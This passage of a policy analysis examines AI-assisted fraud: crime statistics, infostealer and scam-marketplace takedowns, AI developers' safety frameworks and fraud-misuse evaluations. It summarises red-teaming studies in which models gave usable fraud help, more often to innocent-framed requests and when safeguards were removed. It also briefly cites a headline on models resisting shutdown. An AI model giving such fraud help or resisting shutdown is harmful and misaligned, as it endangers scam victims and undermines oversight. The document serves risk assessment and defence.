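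The British figures also allow a rough check on the link from phishing to account takeover. BioCatch, which sells fraud detection, recorded a 140% increase in phishing attempts at nine British financial institutions in 2025, but UK Finance reports that takeovers of card accounts fell by 10% to 82,030, after a peak of 121,650 in 2023. If the same share of phishing attempts had succeeded as before, takeovers should have more than doubled. Cases in which criminals used false or stolen documents to open a card account in someone else's name also fell, by 13%.

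The comparison is loose because BioCatch counts attempts across a limited set of institutions, while UK Finance counts successful frauds. Still, it suggests that banks can stop a larger share of fraud attempts even while criminals make many more of them. The verification company Sumsub found that the volume of identity fraud fell in 2025 while attacks became more complex. This is mostly good news, but Sumsub may also be more likely to miss complex attacks.

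Fraud did grow in another British channel. Criminals used stolen card details for online, phone or mail-order purchases in 3.2 million cases, 13% more than in 2024. Banks often ask for a one-time code before they approve such a purchase, and criminals increasingly trick cardholders into sharing it. The codes have probably still reduced the damage, since the average loss has fallen from £300 to £132 over the past decade.

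### From a breach to later fraud

UK Finance calls data compromise, including hacks of retailers, a major driver of online card fraud, but gives no figure for how much of the fraud starts this way. It also notes that criminals can use data from a breach for months or years, so a breach in one year may not affect that year's fraud figures.

The 2020 study of Gmail users, now mainly of historical interest, linked breaches to the phishing and malware people received, not to later fraud. To measure the link from breach to fraud, researchers could match people in a breach with similar people who weren't, and compare how many in each group had an account taken over or opened in their name over the next few years. Banks and breached companies hold the necessary records, but they would have to share them without creating a new privacy problem.

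Singapore's figures put a rough limit on how often this link involves stolen passwords. In 81% of scams reported there in the first half of 2026, victims sent the money themselves. The police say that in most of these cases the scammer never gained direct control of an account. Scammers can't have used stolen passwords to take the money directly in those cases, although stolen names and phone numbers may have helped them choose whom to call.

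### The Lumma takedown

In May 2025 Microsoft, Europol and several security companies seized websites used by Lumma, a popular infostealer. Cloudflare (2025), which took part, listed the crimes that used data stolen by Lumma, including financial fraud, identity theft and company break-ins that could end in ransomware. Microsoft's *Disrupting Lumma Stealer* said the action would slow attackers down and cut off a major source of their revenue. If the stolen data made a large difference to those crimes, they should have fallen after the seizure.

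The supply of data barely fell. Trend Micro, a security company, found that the number of its customers' accounts that Lumma targeted dipped slightly in May and returned to its usual level during June and July. Another security company, Check Point, found that Lumma's servers registered in Russia were still running. Criminals published messages in which Lumma's developer said that nobody connected with Lumma had been arrested and that everything was working normally.

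Recorded Future (2025) found that several Lumma users were already running other infostealers alongside it, such as Vidar and StealC, partly as insurance against police action.

Later in 2025, somebody published the identities of Lumma's alleged core members, which seems to have hurt the business more than the seizure did. Trend Micro reports that Lumma's activity fell markedly and many customers moved to Vidar and StealC, before Lumma began to recover in the week of 20 October. Because some of the criminal activity had only moved to other suppliers, Lumma's decline is a poor measure of how much data criminals stole in total.

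None of these companies measured whether account takeovers, identity fraud or ransomware fell. A small drop lasting a few weeks would be almost impossible to find in yearly crime figures. Criminals also had plenty of older logs to use, some with session cookies that were still valid. The episode is good evidence of how quickly criminals can replace a tool, but it isn't a real test of how much other crime depends on stolen data.

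A better test would compare weekly counts of new logs from all the main infostealers with banks' weekly counts of account takeovers. The link would be much easier to believe if a takedown cut the total supply of logs for several months and takeovers then fell, while frauds that don't need stolen passwords continued as before.

### Marketplaces and scam compounds

The closure of Huione's guarantee marketplace tested the effect of disrupting a larger part of the criminal supply chain, because its merchants supplied several steps of a scam. In May 2025 the US Treasury moved to designate the parent company as a money-laundering concern. Telegram then banned thousands of the marketplace's channels, and Huione announced that it was closing.

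RUSI's *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams*, a commentary by Tom Robinson of the blockchain-tracing company Elliptic, describes what followed as closer to a rebranding. Huione encouraged its merchants to move to another marketplace, Tudou. According to The Hacker News' *Tudou Guarantee Marketplace* (2026), Huione had bought 30% of Tudou five months earlier. Tudou handled a further $14.6 billion before it closed in early 2026, under pressure from Chinese police.

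A competitor, Xinbi, had also lost its Telegram channels in May 2025, but it opened new ones and now handles about $35 million a day, or almost $13 billion a year. American Banker's *$12 billion crypto scam market Tudou shuts down* reports that Elliptic expected Tudou's trade to spread across dozens of smaller marketplaces. Telegram has since decided to allow such marketplaces, arguing that they help Chinese users get around limits on moving money abroad. The merchants therefore have little reason to leave.

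Much of the trade clearly moved, but it is harder to tell whether it also shrank without a daily total for all the marketplaces before and after May 2025. Merchants must have lost some customers and deposits when they moved. But there is no sign of a large fall in the scams they supplied, since American losses to investment fraud rose by 32% in the year Huione closed. Those losses might have risen further if it had stayed open.

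Police raids on scam compounds remove workers rather than suppliers. Robinson cites an estimate that compounds hold 300,000 trafficked people, so a raid that freed 3,000 of them would reach 1% of the workforce. Accounts of raids usually give the number of arrests but not what happened to scams afterwards. The FBI reports that its joint operations with Indian police against fraudulent call centres led to about 175 arrests in 2025. That year, American complaints about fake technical support rose by 33% and those about fake government officials by 87%. These figures suggest that the arrests were few compared with the size of the problem, but they don't show that the arrests failed, because police tend to do more when a crime is growing.

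The best evidence that losing workers can reduce scams is the Chinese New Year drop in "pig butchering" income that Burns Koven reported. If a week without staff visibly reduces income, a raid that removed a similar share of workers should too, at least until the gangs replaced them. Finding out how long that takes would require data on payments before and after particular raids.

### Acting on banks, telecoms and platforms together

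Singapore has gone further than most countries in acting on several steps of a scam at once. Since June 2024 it has required Meta, Telegram, WeChat and the shopping platform Carousell to take measures against scams. Its telecoms companies blocked more than 260 million suspected scam calls in 2025. Major banks stopped sending card-payment codes by text message to customers who have a more secure method. The police can restrict the bank accounts and phone lines of people who have helped scammers, and by February 2026 they had imposed restrictions on 550 money mules and 801 people who supplied SIM cards.

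Scam cases fell from 51,501 in 2024 to 37,308 in 2025, and losses fell from S$1.11 billion to S$913 million. But four cases made up S$237.9 million of the 2024 losses, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Five Things You Should Know about the Annual Scams and Cybercrime Brief* (2025). Without them, losses would have risen slightly in 2025. That comparison is a little unfair, because 2025 will have had some very large cases too. The figures for the first half of 2026 are more convincing. Total losses fell again, and the median loss fell by 20%, which a few huge cases could not easily have caused.

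In Singapore, some kinds of scam grew while others shrank. In 2025 phishing cases fell by 27%, but cases involving fake government officials more than doubled. In the first half of 2026 losses to fake officials fell by 32%, while losses to business email fraud almost tripled. Scammers may have switched methods, but this didn't make up for all the money they stopped getting, because total losses still fell. They could also have turned to victims in other countries, whose losses wouldn't be in Singapore's figures.

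The platform rules probably helped in 2025, when cases on the regulated services fell by 36.5%, faster than scams as a whole. In the first half of 2026, both fell by about 14%. The police say only "cautiously" that anti-scam measures and public education have made scams harder to carry out.

Singapore is therefore good evidence that scams can fall while AI improves, but poor evidence about whether reducing one kind of scam reduces others. Its government acted on phone lines, bank accounts, websites and social media over the same period, so the fall in phishing could have reduced other scams, or each measure could have reduced its own kind of scam directly. The government could separate these effects by introducing measures against one channel at a time, or for randomly chosen groups of customers first. Officials may prefer not to wait, because losses run to hundreds of millions of dollars.

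Australia's results are more mixed. The ACCC, the competition regulator that runs the National Anti-Scam Centre, puts reported losses 29.7% below their 2022 peak of A$3.1 billion. But losses rose again in 2025, by 7.8% to A$2.18 billion.

The clearest success was against calls and texts, which Australian telecoms companies must try to block. Reports of scam calls in 2025 were 73.7% below their 2021 level. Reports of scam texts fell from 77,365 in 2024 to 29,058 in 2025, according to MPA's *Scam losses rise to $2.18bn despite steadier reporting*. Meanwhile, losses from scams that began online rose by 21%. Reports to Scamwatch, the government's reporting service, fell by a fifth overall, but those involving a loss rose by a quarter. Blocking seems to have stopped many messages that people would have ignored anyway, and perhaps moved some scammers onto social media and websites.

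Consumer Action, an advocacy group, says the 2025 figures are "headed in the wrong direction" despite a law that Parliament passed in February 2025. The figures don't yet show whether the law works, because by March 2026 the government still hadn't named the industries that must follow it. It expected to start with banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms.

The National Anti-Scam Centre had more than 7,500 scam websites removed in 2025 and estimates that this prevented A$89.4 million in losses, or roughly A$12,000 per site. It based the estimate on the average loss per reported site. This may be too high, because a site removed early might never have found a victim, and scammers can put up another one.

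Fraud against British bank customers is the clearest example of one kind of scam shrinking while another grows. Banks check whether the name a customer enters matches the account that will receive the money. This can stop a scammer who pretends to be the customer's solicitor and sends new bank details. UK Finance reports that losses to scammers posing as bank staff or police officers, and to false invoices, were the lowest since 2020. The check does much less against a fake investment company, because the victim intends to pay that company. Losses to investment, romance, purchase and advance-fee scams rose by 35% in 2025, to £437 million.

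Some criminals may have changed methods because of the checks, although investment scams were also growing in countries where British banks have no influence. Victims can take years to realise that an investment was fake, so part of the 2025 increase comes from scams that began earlier.

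## How published risk assessments treat combined misuse

Many AI companies publish a safety framework, a document that describes which model abilities they consider dangerous and how they will respond. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of these documents. One common element is the capability threshold, a level of ability in one area at which a model could cause severe harm and needs new protections.

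Thresholds of this kind are a form of separate scoring. But the leading developers' thresholds mostly leave fraud out altogether, as a comparison of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) shows:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment |
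| Threshold for fraud | None | None | None by that name |
| Where areas meet | Overall risk assessment | Cyber threshold also triggers safeguards against misalignment | "Holistic assessments" |

(A misaligned system is one that acts against the goals of the people who built or use it.)

### What the developers' frameworks leave out

Anthropic's policy covers only catastrophic risks, such as "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and leaves other harms to the company's usage policy and research. The scams in Anthropic's threat reports therefore fall outside the policy's thresholds. Most of the break-ins do too, because the policy has no cyber threshold.

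Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Its policy requires the report to analyse the risk that remains from each threat after the company's protections, and then to assess the overall risk. The policy doesn't explain how to derive the overall assessment from the separate ones, so the report's writers could add up the risks, take the worst one or consider how the threats affect each other.

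Two parts of Anthropic's policy connect different areas of risk. It recommends that developers show that neither customers nor people who steal a model will use it to cause a catastrophe. This covers one link between kinds of misuse, in which a break-in gives someone access to AI. Anthropic also warns that AI able to automate AI research could make all the other threats develop very quickly. That would be a shared cause of those threats rather than a loop in which they reinforce each other.

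According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI counts a capability as relevant only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Romance scams would probably fail the novelty test. That test makes sense for finding new dangers, but it could miss an old crime that grows a lot because several of its steps become cheaper at once.

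Each of OpenAI's categories has its own safeguards. According to the blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a high level of biological or chemical capability triggers security controls and, for models released outside the company, protections against misuse. Only the cyber category also triggers safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI therefore lets a score in one area lead to protections in another, but not because criminals might combine the two.

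Google's category closest to scams is harmful manipulation. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes Google's definition, which covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "in identified high stakes contexts". A scammer who persuades a widow to invest her savings changes her behaviour, but whether this counts depends on which contexts Google has identified. A model can also help a scammer without persuading anyone, for example by picking the wealthiest people out of a stolen database.

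*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that each of Google's critical capability levels has its own protection plan and recommended security level. Google DeepMind (2025) adds that its "holistic assessments" include a comprehensive analysis of a model's capabilities and a decision on whether the risk is acceptable. Listing everything a model can do is a good start, but it is different from asking what a criminal could achieve by using several of those abilities in turn.

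In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) identify a more basic problem: capability thresholds stand in for risk without measuring it. American aviation rules limit failures that would prevent a safe landing to one in a billion flight hours. Capability thresholds usually set no such limit on harm and often leave out conditions outside the model. For fraud, those conditions include the price of stolen data and the supply of money mules.

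### The EU Code and international reports

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) helps developers comply with the AI Act. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the Code requires developers to test a model's capabilities, allow a safety margin for mistakes in their assessments, bring in independent assessors under certain conditions and keep monitoring the model after release. The Code's list of risk sources includes a model's tendencies, the access and tools it has, and the context in which people use it. The Code also refers to risk modelling, which traces how a capability could lead to harm.

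Developers can include links between crimes in their risk modelling, but the Code gives less guidance on how to report them. Its examples of a risk estimate include a label such as "moderate", a combination of probability and impact, and a range of possible losses in euros. Any of these could describe the result of several linked crimes. But a developer who produces one estimate for cyberattacks and another for manipulation still has to decide how to account for harm that involves both.

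Ziosi and colleagues find that developers have no specific guidance on how to present several routes to the same harm. They also suggest that a risk may consist of several interacting scenarios, none of them dominant. In their view, researchers have not yet agreed on how to capture these interactions.

The Code has not replaced the companies' own frameworks. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the Code and a California AI transparency law, but it still bases its management of the most serious risks on its Preparedness Framework.

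The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). The conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, sorts risks into five areas of its own. It stresses that these areas are not independent and that a single incident often involves several of them, then rates the evidence and severity for each area separately.

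Those areas are much broader than the misuse channels in earlier sections. "Misuse and Criminal Risks" includes fraud, cyberattacks and access to dangerous knowledge, so a loop in which data theft leads to scams and scams lead to more data theft would fall within one area. A rating based on actual losses would include the loop's effects, but it wouldn't help a government decide whether to spend money on data security or identity checks.

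### One system and one harmful use

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) sets out three stages for assessing whether people will misuse an AI system. Researchers ask whether the system can do a harmful task at all, how well it does so compared with other methods, and whether anyone uses it that way. For phishing, testers might first try to get a model to write one convincing email. An experiment such as the German university's could then compare the model's cost and click rate with a human writer's. Finally, the developer could check its account records for phishing.

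The framework examines one system and one use at a time, but the use can be as broad as emptying a bank account, so researchers could apply it to a complete crime. However, Goldstein and Sastry already consider the list of possible misuses almost endless, and combinations make it much longer. Ten misuse channels have 90 possible links between them, counting each direction separately.

Choosing which system to assess is also difficult, because criminals may use several at once, as the dating-app studio did. Researchers have found that people can misuse models in combination even when each model seems safe by itself.

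*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that evaluators need to consider how often criminals would use a capability and how much damage they would do with it. Criminals are more likely to adopt AI if it cuts their costs, lets them attack more people, requires little skill or helps them avoid defences.

AI-written phishing seems to meet most of these conditions, yet the FBI saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. An industry group's count of phishing attacks dropped suddenly that year, and the group attributed the drop to the closure of Freenom, which gave away web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda conclude that writing emails is probably not what limits phishing. They also cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers deliberately make some messages unconvincing so that only the most susceptible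 people reply. If he is right, tests of how convincing an AI's emails are may measure the wrong skill.

Their reasoning about impact is weaker. They expect AI-written emails to have a limited effect partly because writing is "just one small part" of a phishing operation. An assessor could make the same argument about finding victims, building websites and opening bank accounts, and would then miss the combined effect of AI helping with every step.

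### A test that follows a whole fraud

The UK AI Security Institute's *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* comes closer to testing a complete crime. It divides fraud into six stages: planning, researching targets, faking identities or documents, deceiving the victim, avoiding detection and scaling up.

The researchers wrote two prompts for each stage of a romance scam, an identity theft and the impersonation of a chief executive. They wrote separate versions for a beginner, a lone criminal with technical skills and an organised group. Some versions stated the criminal purpose, while others gave an innocent reason, such as preparing a talk on security. The researchers ran 1,674 conversations of 12 prompts each, using 14 models. GPT-4.1 graded all 20,088 answers on two six-point scales, one for how ready the material was to use and one for how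 far it went beyond a web search.

On the first scale, 88.5% of answers were refusals or contained only generic information, while 5.6% provided something a criminal could use immediately. For open-weight models with their safeguards removed, the share of immediately usable answers was 22.5%. Innocent-sounding requests also got more help than openly criminal ones. Averages across all the models may understate what a determined criminal could get, since he can choose the most helpful model.

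The test covers six stages but not the links between them. The researchers fixed every prompt in advance. A model could refer back to its earlier answers, but nobody tried to use those answers to carry out the next stage. The overall averages also don't show whether the useful answers came at the stages where criminals most need help. The stages don't include laundering the money, which may be the hardest part for many criminals. The test used only text, so it also left out voice cloning and face-swapping.

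A model can also help people who already know what to do. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose measuring this by comparing people who do a task with ordinary tools, such as a search engine, to people who also have an AI model. The uplift ratio is the performance of the people with AI divided by the performance of those without. The AI also attempts the task alone, to show how much the people contributed.

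Vaccaro and colleagues recommend making a study large enough to detect the smallest uplift ratio that would be a safety concern, and give 5 as an example. Evaluators who applied a threshold of 5 to one step at a time could miss a serious combined effect. In the earlier three-step fraud, AI raised the success rate of each step from 20% to 40%. The uplift ratio for each step is only 2, so all three would pass, but the ratio for the complete fraud is 8.

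### What large companies disclose

Banks, shops and online platforms see parts of a fraud that AI developers don't, but most large companies say little about AI risks in public. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for mentions of 24 AI risks. Of the 100 largest companies, 29% acknowledged AI-assisted fraud and scams as a risk, 35% acknowledged weapons and cyberattacks, and 26% acknowledged loss of privacy. Among the largest 1,000, an estimated 11% acknowledged the fraud risk.

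Companies in more vulnerable sectors were more likely to acknowledge the risk of AI-assisted fraud. Among the top 100 companies, 49% of those in sectors that experts considered extremely vulnerable did so, compared with 14% of those in moderately vulnerable sectors.

These figures count each risk separately, so they don't show how many companies have considered the links between risks. The categories already contain some links. For instance, the study's definition of privacy loss mentions that leaked data can assist identity theft, which could also count as fraud.

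Saeri and colleagues also found that 71 of the 100 largest companies described some measures against AI risks, but rarely said which risk each measure addressed. If a bank reports only that it has improved its identity checks, outsiders can't tell whether it is trying to stop fake customers, account takeovers or money laundering.

A company may manage a risk well without publishing anything about it, so the study is better evidence of what outsiders can learn than of what companies do. It also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not listed on a stock exchange.

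### The case for separate scores

Separate scores are easier to test than combined ones. A developer can give each new model the same hacking tasks and see whether it does better than the last one. A combined score also requires estimates of how strongly different crimes affect one another, which hardly anyone has measured. If AI helps every kind of crime equally and doesn't change how strongly they affect one another, separate scores based on actual crime figures can be exactly right.

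Even single capabilities are becoming harder to assess. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so required judgements "more subjective than we would like". A judgement about combined misuse would also depend on several uncertain links, which could make it almost impossible to check.

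A separate score can also make a danger in one area easier to notice. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion only the night before. If OpenAI had averaged the cyber result with lower scores in other areas, the danger might have been much less obvious. This is a strong reason to keep separate thresholds when adding combined assessments.

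The other main argument is about responsibility. If a model writes working malware, its developer can retrain the model or ban the customer, but it can't improve a bank's identity checks or block scam calls. A single score for fraud would depend on banks, telecoms companies and other AI developers, and each of them could blame a bad result on the rest. Anthropic makes a similar point about catastrophic risk. It says that this risk depends on several developers, so it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own.

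But developers can control how much their models help one kind of misuse lead to another. Anthropic can't prevent every data theft, but it can test how well Claude picks out people worth targeting in a stolen database, and try to stop it from doing so. A developer could reasonably be held responsible for its model's contribution, even if not for everything that follows.

Scoring each company separately can also hide a rise in total risk. Ziosi and colleagues describe how developers increasingly measure marginal risk, the extra risk from a new model compared with a baseline such as a competitor's model or their own previous one. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can look acceptable while the total keeps rising. Anthropic partly addresses this in its policy by promising to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even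 if it adds little to the risk from competitors' models.

### What could be added, and at what cost

Shared scenarios would probably be the easiest addition. In an example from Ziosi and colleagues, a criminal group attacking small businesses with ransomware uses AI to collect email addresses, write malware and compose phishing messages. Several developers could test their models on every step of the same scenario. Banks and security companies could estimate the steps that AI developers can't see, and researchers could use the results in numerical models of the whole attack. The World Internet Conference similarly calls for coordinated evaluations that produce comparable evidence.

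The participants would need to agree on the scenarios and update them as criminals change their methods. Developers might also focus on making their models refuse the steps in the test and work less on the others. Publishing too much detail could help criminals, so the UK institute withheld its full account of how AI could assist at each stage of a fraud.

Pooled incident data would take more resources to collect but could show which links between kinds of misuse matter in practice. The World Internet Conference recommends shared incident reporting across platforms, sectors and regions. In its assessment of 24 countries, fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. It also cites an OECD monitor that collected about 4,600 media reports of AI incidents and hazards in 2025, up from 2,700 in 2024. News reports help identify new kinds of misuse,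 but they seldom trace a victim's data back to the breach it came from.

Some companies already have to report incidents privately. According to Saeri and colleagues, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and European financial companies report major IT incidents to their own regulators. If a criminal used a stolen API key to run a scam and a false bank account to collect the money, the evidence could be split between these two reporting systems or appear in neither.

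To connect such reports, investigators would need to record where the criminal got the data, which AI service he used and which account received the money. They would also have to remove duplicates, as Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre does. Companies would have to share sensitive information about customers, and the combined database would attract data thieves.

Saeri and colleagues propose a lighter requirement for public reporting. All large companies would report on a few common risks, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. Companies in vulnerable sectors would report on more risks. Banks, for example, would have to cover fraud. Companies would also report on any risks they are responsible for because of their role in AI. Regulators could extend this by asking banks how much of the fraud they report starts with stolen data. The main danger is that companies would copy the same vague paragraph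 into their annual reports every year.

Tests of whole operations would give the most direct evidence. Researchers could ask volunteers to carry out a mock fraud against an imitation shop and bank, with invented customers and fake money. Half the volunteers would use AI, and the researchers would count how many in each group got the money out.

In the earlier three-step example, researchers would need roughly 140 people in each group to have a 95% chance of detecting AI's effect on one step. For the complete fraud, they would need roughly 300 per group, because very few people would succeed without AI. This is fewer than the 420 per group needed for three separate trials, but each volunteer would have to do much more work. The imitation bank would also have to respond realistically, or researchers would learn little about how often criminals could keep the money.

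Vaccaro and colleagues warn that large trials with people can take months, while new models appear much faster. They suggest using earlier trials to predict a new model's uplift from its scores on cheaper tests, and running another trial only as a spot check or when the prediction is worrying. To predict uplift for a complete fraud, researchers could use scores for every step, including laundering.
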